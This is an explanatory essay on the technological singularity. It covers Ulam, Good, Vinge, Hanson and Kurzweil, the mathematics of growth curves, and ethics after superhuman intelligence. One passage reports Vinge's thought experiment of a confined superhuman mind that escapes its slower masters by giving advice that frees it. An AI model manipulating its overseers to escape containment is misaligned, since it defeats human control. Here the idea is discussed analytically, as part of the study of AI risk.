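# The technological singularity and the proposal of a moral singularity

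## Singularities, discontinuities and moral progress: the basic terms

The technological singularity is a proposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee or direct. An early version of the idea dates from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards a point past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made the idea famous, Vinge by stressing the limits of prediction and Kurzweil by stressing ever faster growth. Other writers have since asked whether moral beliefs, laws and conduct could one day change as abruptly as technology is supposed to. They disagree about what that would involve, and "moral singularity" is an umbrella term for their proposals.

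The question is hard to answer because the word "singularity" has so many meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009), at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine in the literature on technology alone. Two matter most for a comparison with ethics: "infinite progress", in which the rate of progress goes to infinity at a finite date, and a "prediction horizon", past which nobody can foresee the future from present knowledge. These two meanings draw on different sciences, though they are easy to confuse.

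### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The standard example is 1/x. At x = 0.1 the function equals 10, at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000, and at zero it has no value, because division by zero has no meaning. The function is still predictable near zero, because 1/x can be calculated for any other value of x, however small.

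Some formulas that physicists use to describe the world contain the same kind of point. In Newton's theory, the gravitational potential of a point particle grows without limit as the distance to the particle shrinks to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) cites this as a case where nobody seriously believes that anything in nature becomes infinite, because the theory is being used outside the range in which it works. General relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity, is a harder case. On the most widely accepted definition, a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that ends after a finite length and cannot be extended. Many physicists see this too as a failure of the theory, while others accept singularities as real features of the world. Either way, general relativity by itself puts no limits on how a singularity may behave,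 so physicists cannot use it to predict what happens there.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argued that futurists took the word "singularity" from black holes rather than from mathematics. A black hole contains a singularity and has an event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape from inside. In his account, people before the technological singularity cannot foresee what follows it, just as outside observers cannot see past the horizon into a black hole.

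Someone who falls through an event horizon notices nothing unusual, and no local measurement could reveal that she had crossed it. Only a distant observer loses sight of her. A prediction horizon would likewise depend on where the forecaster stands. A villager in 1500 could hardly have foreseen the year 2000, yet the generations in between did not each live through a rupture. Change can therefore be beyond prediction without being infinitely fast. A quantity can also grow without limit and stay predictable, as 1/x does when x falls towards zero.

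### Exponential and finite-time growth

A worked example makes the mathematical sense more exact. Let W stand for a stock of knowledge, the letter that the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used for "world knowledge". Suppose that existing knowledge helps people to produce more of it. The simplest assumption is

dW/dt = kW

where dW/dt is the speed at which W grows and k is a constant. Doubling the stock doubles the speed. The solution is exponential growth, W = W₀eᵏᵗ, where W₀ is the stock at the start. W eventually passes any level one cares to name, but it is finite at every date.

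Now suppose that the feedback is stronger, so that doubling the stock quadruples the speed:

dW/dt = kW²

Dividing both sides by W² and integrating gives 1/W₀ − 1/W = kt, and hence

W = 1/(1/W₀ − kt)

The denominator falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(kW₀). As t approaches this value, W goes to infinity, just as 1/x does when x falls towards zero. This is called a finite-time singularity. With W₀ = 1, k = 0.05 and time in years, the two curves run as follows.

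| Year | Exponential growth (kW) | Finite-time growth (kW²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Both curves start at 5 per cent a year, and after five years an observer with imperfect data might not be able to tell them apart. The exponential curve doubles every 14 years, or just under. The other doubles in ten years, then five, then two and a half and so on, and these intervals add up to exactly 20 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) concluded from this sort of arithmetic that a feedback process can reach a singularity only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each trip takes a fixed time, no increase in the gain per trip can produce one.

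*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives a general solution that has a singularity not only for an exponent of 2 but for exponents even slightly above 1, though the singularity comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1. With W₀ and k both set to 1, an exponent of 1.1 gives a singularity at t = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 gives one at t = 100. Not all growth faster than exponential produces a singularity, however. Ord gives the counterexample dA/dt = A log A, where A measures the capability of an AI system. Starting from a value above 1, A grows as the exponential of an exponential and overtakes every ordinary exponential curve, but it never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns also describes exponential growth whose rate grows exponentially, so it does not by itself imply a finite-time singularity.

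Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some economists have even rejected every model with an exponent above 1, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thought they rejected these models too quickly, since a model can fit well for a long time and fail only near the critical date, when some factor it omits becomes dominant. The worked example clearly fails past that date, since its formula gives W = −20, a negative stock of knowledge, for year 21. On this reading, which Ord shares, a singularity in the equation marks a date before which growth must depart from the equation. Physicists treat the infinities in Newton's theory in much the same way.

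Whether a curve has a singularity also depends on the choice of measure. Someone who recorded 1/W instead of W would see a straight line that fell from 1 to 0.5 in ten years and to zero in twenty. Computing speed has accepted units, which limit the freedom to redraw the curve, but moral goodness has none. Some plausible measures of it, such as the share of people who live free from slavery, cannot diverge because they stop at 100 per cent. A literal finite-time singularity in ethics would need an unbounded moral quantity and a reason to measure it on that scale.

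### Three kinds of discontinuity

However, a moral singularity might require only a discontinuity, or sharp break in a trend, rather than infinite growth. The three kinds of discontinuity are a jump in level, a lasting change of rate, and a point past which prediction fails. An imaginary country can show how one kind can occur without the others. Its electorate is 5 million men and grows by 1 per cent a year, in step with the population.

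Suppose first that parliament sets a date on which women will get the vote. On that day the electorate doubles, but its growth rate stays at 1 per cent a year. Anyone who read the announcement could have forecast this.

Suppose instead that parliament eases the property qualification for voting a little each year, on a published timetable, so that the electorate now grows by 4 per cent a year. The growth rate changes when the scheme begins and stays changed, but the number of voters does not jump. The timetable makes it easy to work out how many voters there will be in later years.

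In the third case, a new constitution hands the question to an assembly whose reasoning no outsider can follow. Forecasters can no longer predict whether the electorate will triple or vanish. The assembly leaves the law alone, and the electorate goes on growing by 1 per cent. A historian who plotted the figures afterwards would find no break in them, although they had become unpredictable on the day the constitution took effect.

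This last kind of discontinuity concerns what forecasters can know, while a jump and a change of rate are features of the curve. Evidence of one kind is not by itself evidence of another. The curve for kW² has no discontinuity of any kind before year 20. It rises smoothly under a single rule, and anyone who knows the rule can calculate the curve at any point before then.

Steady change can also look sudden. Sandberg describes a "linear singularity", based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. People notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it, so the machines seem to stand still for a long time and then shoot past humans, even though their progress never accelerates. Observers of moral change could make a similar mistake if opinion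 shifted slowly for decades and they noticed only when a law passed.

### Moral change and moral progress

Moral change is any change in moral beliefs, norms, laws or conduct, for better or worse. A country undergoes moral change whether it abolishes torture or brings it back. Moral progress is moral change for the better, so identifying it requires a standard for what counts as better.

In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer (2023) separates the concept of moral progress from the standards used to judge it. For him, the phrase means only that "things improve, morally speaking", and he endorses Dale Jamieson's definition, on which progress occurs when a later state of affairs is morally better than an earlier one or when right acts become more common. Ruth Macklin's 1977 definition included more, holding that a society progresses as it tolerates less suffering and gives more recognition to human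 dignity. Sauer agrees that these are improvements but objects to making them part of the definition, because someone who denied that they were improvements would be making a moral mistake rather than misusing a word. Few people now dispute that the abolition of slavery and the end of foot-binding were progress, but biomedical enhancement of human beings divides opinion. In disputed cases, the strength of a claim of progress depends on how well its standard is defended.

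Moral progress can also occur in some respects but not others. People may better understand what is right or why, change their norms (the rules they expect one another to follow), change the law, or behave better. Slave-owners could come to believe that slavery is wrong and still keep their slaves. A legislature could abolish slavery while forced labour continued. Owners could also free their slaves because slavery no longer paid, without any improvement in their moral beliefs. Sauer notes a similar ambiguity in the statement that American society has become less racist over fifty years, which could mean that people adopted better values or that they lived up more fully to values they already had. Michele Moody-Adams has argued that moral progress seldom consists in discovering new principles, and Sauer suspects that better compliance with existing values is far more common. If they are right,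 even a sudden burst of moral discovery might leave most of the needed improvement still to be made.

Philosophers disagree about whether an improvement has to come from morality itself to count as moral progress. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reserve the term for gains that come through people's moral capacities, such as better moral concepts, reasoning or motives. They hesitate to apply it even to the long decline in violence, because they think new institutions produced the decline by making peaceful conduct serve people's self-interest. Sauer finds this too narrow and also counts morally welcome social change, partly because even a fall in deaths from disease or lightning usually depends on human cooperation and knowledge.

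His wider notion fits much ordinary talk of progress, but it complicates any comparison with technology. If lower infant mortality counts as moral progress, then a technological singularity that cured most diseases would by definition bring a leap in moral progress, regardless of what happened to people's values. The narrower notion leaves open whether ethics would change along with technology.

What "better" can mean depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They can treat progress in moral knowledge much like progress in science, as beliefs coming closer to the truth, and can count conduct as improving when it comes closer to what is in fact right. Anti-realists reject such truths but can still speak of progress, because a society may get better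 at solving the problems of living together, or live more consistently by its members' values. Sauer, an anti-realist, says that the main reason for thinking that progress requires moral facts is convergence. If cultures start out disagreeing and gradually come to agree, their growing recognition of moral truth would explain why. He replies that cultures did not start out in such disagreement, since he finds strong evidence that people across cultures and periods have always shared basic moral values. The dispute affects how far a moral leap could go. A realist can allow that the truth lies far from everything people now believe, so that a great moral discovery might look monstrous at first. An anti-realist who measures progress by the values people already hold would have much more trouble calling such a change an improvement.

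## Vinge's singularity: minds greater than human and the limit of prediction

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He based his idea of the singularity on von Neumann's remark about accelerating technology and I. J. Good's argument about machines that design machines.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

Von Neumann's remark survives only at second hand, in Ulam's 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*. Ulam reported that they had talked of change that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He had known von Neumann for 25 years, but he was writing after his friend's death and paraphrased the conversation instead of quoting it. When he sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline, so the exact wording is probably not very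 reliable. Vinge (1993) pointed out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann used the word "singularity" but seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, with no superhuman intellect behind it.

Vinge's idea of a superhuman intellect came from Good, a British mathematician. Good (1966) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Vinge dates to 1965, by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that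 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Philosophers have since stated his argument more formally.

In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, Vinge applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. According to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, which dates the column ten years too late, he called the creation of the first such machine "the Singularity".

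His 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, went much further. Vinge described routes to superhuman intelligence that Good's passage had left out, put dates on the event, argued that nobody could prevent or contain it, and asked what would become of ethics. He also insisted that without superhuman intelligence there would be no singularity, only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He still held this view in 2008, when he said in an interview published by Orban in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that without superhuman intelligence, progress would probably never become too fast for people to understand.

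### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge did not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Once such minds drive progress, it will go much faster, and part of that progress will be the creation of minds more intelligent still.
3. People cannot model minds far beyond their own.
4. So people's models of the future will fail once such minds shape events.

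Vinge saw four ways superhuman minds might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman mind. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the combination counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on that trend. He suspected that linking people to computers would be easier than building pure AI, because it starts from a mind that already works. He guessed that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

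Vinge did not think governments could stop the process, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country which banned it would only let another develop it first. He had a similar objection to building safety rules into the machines. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

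Vinge supported his claim about speed with an analogy. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, in which each design succeeds or fails in the real world. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations even faster would leave human progress as far behind as humans have left the other animals.

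The economist Robin Hanson was not convinced. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998 and that 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians mailing list. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up with the processors behind it, whether brains or chips. He thought two facts contradicted this. Progress accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although brains ran no faster. Computers then became enormously faster without much further acceleration in progress.

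Hal Finney, another participant, suggested that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference, and that they were still too weak to have done so. Hanson answered that computing power might come to dominate the economy and still produce a doubling only every two years or so (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He was not sure that this was fast enough for the event Vinge described.

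Vinge offered no growth model in return. He reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technology kept progressing for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He left open whether the change would be fast or slow, or would happen at all. Hanson gave up and complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean little more than big changes once superhumans arrive. His complaint was fair about speed, since Vinge's case for very rapid change still rested on the comparison with natural selection.

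Vinge ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked second the possibility that programmers would never learn to manage very complex software, so no singularity would happen. He made up a law for this second case, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", without claiming that it was true. Under this law, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubled every two years, software would gain the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what computers could do.

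### The dates

Vinge's forecast is easy to misquote because he gave two sets of dates. In the abstract of the 1993 essay, he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the body of the essay, he predicted that superhuman intelligence would actually be created within the same thirty years. He then noted the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. To avoid being accused of moving the deadline, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

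Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023. As of late 2026, AI systems match or beat specialists at a growing number of tasks, but nobody has shown one that far surpasses people in all intellectual work, as Good's definition requires. Vinge, who died in March 2024, was therefore wrong about 2023, at least if he was predicting the arrival of such minds. Whether the means to create them existed by then is harder to settle, since someone might yet succeed with hardware that was already available in 2023. His outer limit of 2030 is still about four years away.

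He also described what people would see if he was wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computer hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex design work. Computing power has kept growing, which counts against that scenario.

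### Faster minds and deeper minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a human brain. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed, though he found it hard to say exactly what else.

Vinge argued that nobody could safely keep even a weakly superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for two years while about one minute passed for the masters. Vinge thought the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free.

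But speed has limits, which Vinge illustrated with a dog. At a million times its normal speed, a dog's mind would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours. Vinge doubted that this "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result, but much of the improvement would then come from the rewiring.

The two kinds of superhumanity support different parts of his argument. A very fast human mind might speed up progress, but people could still follow its reasoning given enough time, much as a historian can work through a century's records in a few years. Vinge's claim that people *cannot* model superhuman minds depends on strong superhumanity. His evidence for it is the gap between humans and other animals. The dog example makes it plausible that speed alone cannot close such a gap, but it gives no reason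 to believe that a similar gap exists above humans.

### How much would stay predictable?

Hanson doubted that there was one. He thought a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas any creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the stronger view, but he had come to find Hanson's picture more plausible over the years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one but draw on far better unconscious processing, like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Ten years later he was still using the goldfish comparison, and he told Orban that he was probably more inclined than most people to believe that nobody could see past the singularity.

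Finney accepted the comparison with animals but drew a different conclusion from it. Insects may not understand anything, but the simple model of the world built into their behaviour often works when they meet people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, who do sometimes try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around people without any idea of what people are thinking. Humans might likewise be able to predict some simple things about posthumans, however far beyond them the posthumans' thoughts were.

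Vinge's posts in the same collection do not discuss the insect example. Finney's argument refutes the claim that *nothing* would be predictable, but the predictions it allows are crude and may leave out what matters most. Running from movement protects a cockroach from a shoe but not from poison bait, because nothing in the cockroach's model of the world corresponds to the bait. People who could predict posthumans only in this way might be right nearly all the time and still fail to predict a decision that wiped them out.

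The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more practical difficulty in Hanson's discussion. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to bring it about one way rather than another. Vinge wanted people to try. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions, though he conceded that the right nudge might not be obvious. His advice makes sense only if people can foresee some of the consequences, so he needs the milder claim that the future would become much less understandable. Hanson said that he could hardly object to that version.

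The milder claim also fits Vinge's use of the word "singularity" as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. In an earlier post to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that if failed prediction defines the singularity, it does not occur for anyone who finds a way to predict something meaningful about what comes after.

Some people on the list therefore preferred to speak of a "horizon", which recedes as one approaches it. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman might see it that way, but the word bothered him because it implies that the same person makes the whole journey. One could call a child an enhanced four-cell embryo, but the change seemed to him too great for that description. He expected superhuman minds to challenge the idea of a lasting self in a similar way, and his view of ethics depends on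 this.

### Good and evil after the singularity

Vinge did not expect the new era to be safe. He named human extinction as one possibility and thought there might be worse ones. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, for instance as components of larger systems. Some of these might only process signals, while others might be very like people but so single-mindedly dedicated that they would be put in a mental hospital today. He suggested that readers think about how people treat animals to judge how the superhumans might behave.

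Vinge mentioned a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he had heard of in the 1960s and attributed to Good, though he could never find the source. He paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He called it a wonderful, paradoxical idea and said that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

Suppose there are three minds, A, B and C, in rising order of power. People often treat one another well because the other party can return the favour or hit back, but A is too weak to do either to B. Any reward for B's kindness to A would have to come from C, which has nobody above it and gains nothing by rewarding B. Once B works this out, it loses its self-interested reason to be kind to A. In a longer chain of minds, the same reasoning would remove that reason at each level, starting from the top. The rule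 could still hold if no mind were ever sure that it was the most powerful one, or if the powerful simply cared about the weak. Vinge drew only modest hope from the rule. If people could follow it, their success might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe.

At the end of the essay, Vinge made the bolder claim that, from one angle, even the best possible future looked a lot like the worst. In that future, humans might become their own successors and live for as long as the universe lasted. But a mind that stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. It would have to grow, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the person it had started as. Superhuman minds would also exchange information far faster than speech allows. They might copy and merge pieces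 of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem.

Vinge concluded that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He argued that this frame assumes "isolated, immutable minds" with only slow and narrow links between them. On this view, people would be unable to foresee what superhuman minds did, and some of the moral concepts they use to judge conduct might no longer apply to it. Vinge did not argue that greater intelligence makes a mind morally better. He suggested only that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human, who would carry the violent legacy of evolution.

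Vinge believed that some notions of ethics would still apply after the singularity. He saw "glimmerings" of them in the Meta-Golden Rule and, perhaps, in rules that would separate self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them, meaning the amount of information it can carry per second. Two processors that shared nearly all their thoughts might count as one self, while two that could only talk would count as two. But bandwidth varies by degrees and can change from hour to hour. Such a rule would need a cut-off, and a mind might escape a debt by changing its bandwidth to cross that cut-off.

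Vinge gave a fuller picture in a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies in Hanson's discussion. He took bacteria and business corporations as his models. Bacteria of very different types swap genes, so the losers in their competition often contribute to later solutions. Corporations change size all the time, and a failed company's knowledge can survive elsewhere. Superhuman minds might similarly join to work on an extremely complex problem, then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size, when that was more efficient. He thought such a world would be frightening but need not be cruel.

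This picture may also supply the incentive Vinge could not find for following the Meta-Golden Rule. A large mind that expects to split one day into several small ones has a selfish reason to want small minds treated well. The reason is weaker for a mind that can choose never to divide, and such a mind might well be the most powerful of all.

### Duties between minds that copy and merge

Vinge's claim can be tested on particular duties, though he did not do this himself. Suppose that Ruth borrows £1,000, promises to repay it and then makes an exact copy of herself. Both Ruths remember making the promise. It would be odd for the lender to collect £2,000, and just as odd for each Ruth to avoid paying by saying that the other owes the money. A sensible rule would make them jointly liable for a single debt. If Ruth instead merges with her friend Omar, the merged mind could take over what each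 of them owed, as a company formed by a merger usually does. Promises about money or work can therefore survive copying and merging if people agree on rules of succession. More personal promises are harder to preserve. If Ruth has promised to be faithful to her husband, he cannot use any rule about shared liability to work out which of the two Ruths is his wife, or whether one betrays him by living with someone else.

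Copying and merging minds would undermine punishment more. If Ruth commits a murder and then copies herself, both Ruths remember it and both have the character that led to it. Punishing both doubles the suffering for a single crime, and choosing one by lot seems arbitrary. If she made the copy *before* the murder, the copy is innocent, however similar the two may be. Merging is an even harder case, because when a murderer merges with nine innocent people, nobody can punish the guilty part without also punishing the rest. The idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer then no longer clearly applies to anyone. Punishment could still serve some other purposes, since a court could order the merged mind to compensate the victim's family or restrain it from doing further harm.

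The ordinary principle of consent works well enough when a person is copied, although it has to apply to more people. Suppose that Ruth agrees to a painful medical experiment and the researchers then run it on her copy. The copy remembers agreeing, but consent normally includes the right to change one's mind, and the copy is now a separate person who can do so. The researchers would have to ask the copy again, just as they would have to stop if Ruth withdrew. The principle fails when Ruth and Omar consent to an irreversible merger. Each can refuse beforehand, but afterwards neither exists separately to withdraw, and the merged mind may have wishes that neither of them had.

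Copying and merging minds would most disrupt the duties that tie a person to her own past or future. Other duties hardly depend on who someone was yesterday. There is a reason to stop a mind's pain whether that mind is an original, a copy or a temporary merger of forty others, and a lie deceives whoever is listening now. Vinge's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Minds that copy and merge would need new rules about responsibility and ownership, and perhaps about how many votes each should have, but it would still be wrong for them to be cruel to each other.

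His argument also leaves out the people who decline to change. They would remain separate minds that communicate slowly, as the classical frame assumes, and a superhuman mind with no fixed boundaries could still starve them or lie to them. Vinge hoped that they would receive "benign treatment". He applied the classical frame to the world after the singularity when he asked how bad it could be, answered "pretty bad", and gave human extinction as his first example.

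## Kurzweil's singularity: accelerating returns

Kurzweil, who founded companies that made reading machines and speech-recognition software, argued from growth curves, whereas Vinge had argued from the nature of superhuman minds. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology speeds up because it builds on its own results, as biological evolution did before it. He expressed the law in equations in 2001 and based his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* on it.

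### How the law works

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described two kinds of feedback. First, the products of one stage help create the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, but they now design new chips on computers, which work out many of the details. In biology, DNA played a similar role by recording evolution's earlier experiments. Second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money, so its rate of growth also increases.

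No single method improves for ever. Kurzweil calls each method a "paradigm" and describes its progress as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. As one paradigm nears its limit, engineers turn to another, which has often already found some minor use. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller without losing the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors were selling in portable radios, and they replaced vacuum tubes in computers too. Kurzweil counts five paradigms of computing since the American census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

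### The equations

Kurzweil's first model has two equations:

V = C₁W

W = C₂∫₀ᵗ V dt

V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, in calculations per second. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, t is time, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge. In the second, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

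This did not fit his data. Kurzweil had plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and an exponential curve would have had the same doubling time throughout. Instead, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He therefore added N, the amount that people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially as well:

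N = C₄^(C₅t)

W = C₂∫₀ᵗ NV dt

C₄ and C₅ are constants that set how fast spending rises. Now dW/dt = C₁C₂NW, so the growth rate of knowledge is C₁C₂N, which itself grows exponentially. If W₀ is the stock of knowledge at the start and b stands for C₅ ln C₄, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(C₁C₂/b)(eᵇᵗ − 1)]

This is double-exponential growth. Kurzweil left out W₀, the starting knowledge, without which nothing in his equations would grow. He also made a mistake in solving them, printing V = Cₐ(C_b^(C_c t))^(C_d t), with four new constants, and calling it a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the exponent in his formula grows only as t² and the growth rate rises linearly.

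The formula that he fitted to the data is a true double exponential:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The formula reaches that figure late in 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains in 2049, the same years he forecast.

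None of these formulas has a finite-time singularity. The fitted curve gives about 10⁵⁸ calculations per second for 2100, which is still finite. The absence of a singularity depends on Kurzweil's assumption that spending, N, depends only on the date. But his written explanation is that spending rises because computers improve. If N rose in proportion to W, the equation would become dW/dt = kW², which does have a finite-time singularity.

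### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known figure is his forecast that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He based it on the claim that the "paradigm-shift rate", or overall rate of technical progress, doubles every decade. This claim is separate from the equations above, in which the growth rate of computing takes about 57 years to double.

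Kurzweil's sum works if the rate of progress in 2000 is 1 and each decade is counted at its final rate: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. But this applies the 2010 rate to the whole first decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,760 years. The same shortcut explains his claim that a century of progress would take only 25 years. Ten years at rate 2, ten at rate 4 and five at rate 8 make exactly 100, but with smooth doubling a century of progress takes 30 years.

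In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the twentieth century at about 20 years of progress. The shortcut gives the same figure when the doubling runs backwards from 2000, but it also makes the rate in 1900 about a thousandth of the rate in 2000. Kurzweil had written that a paradigm shift took a century or two in AD 1000 and only a few years by his own time. At a thousandth of the rate, a shift that took five years in 2000 would have taken about 5,000 years in 1900, far longer than in the Middle Ages. Kurzweil did say that the acceleration was itself increasing, so he could answer that the rate used to double more slowly. But then the twentieth century contained much more than 20 years of progress, and the twenty-first would not bring a thousand times as much.

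He also wrote in 2005 that the next "twenty years" of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. Bess continued the series in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, and called the result absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate of progress doubled every decade instead, progress would not become infinite at any date. Successive "twenty years" of progress would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and these intervals shrink slowly enough that their sum has no limit.

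A "year of progress" is harder to define. The most natural reading is the number of paradigm shifts that a year brought at the rate of 2000. This requires counting innovations and treating them as equal in size, although the number of inventions could rise a thousandfold while each one mattered less. Computing power is easier to measure, but it gives very different answers depending on how a year of progress is defined. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, computing power doubled about every 1.2 years in 2000, and the twenty-first century contains about 163 doublings. If a year of progress means a year's worth of doublings at the 2000 rate, the century brings 196 years of it. If it means that year's increase in the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the century brings more than 10⁴⁹ years. The figure of 20,000 is therefore a poor guide to how different life in 2100 would be.

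### A rupture that depends on the observer

Kurzweil quoted Vinge's 1993 essay at length, but he used "singularity" differently, to mean the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve. He wrote in both 2001 and 2005 that growth rates would remain finite, with no mathematical discontinuity. History would appear to rupture only to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

Kurzweil (2006) clarified what he meant by the singularity in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to an essay by the writer Kevin Kelly. He explained that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole and has nothing to do with infinity. He added that people can reason about life beyond the historical horizon, just as they can about the inside of a black hole. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) presents Kurzweil's singularity as the point where the rate of progress shoots towards infinity,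 a reading he had rejected.

Vinge thought that people could not foresee the future because they would be unable to understand superhuman minds. In Kurzweil's account, the obstacle is mostly the speed of change, and people can overcome it by merging with their machines. Someone whose thinking accelerated along with technology might never notice a break. Even without enhancement, people adapt quickly. Damien Broderick remarked in *Nanofactories, Gang Wars, and “Feelies”* (2006) that camera phones would have seemed laughable 25 years earlier, yet nobody noticed them after the first few days. The only discontinuity possible on Kurzweil's curve is in people's ability to predict the future, and his dated forecasts show that he did not expect them to lose it completely.

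Kurzweil placed the singularity in a history of the universe with six epochs, distinguished by how patterns of information exist and develop. In the first four, which cover the past, information exists first in atoms, then in DNA, then in brains and then in technology. He forecast the last two. The singularity begins in the fifth, when human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns the matter of the universe into something that thinks.

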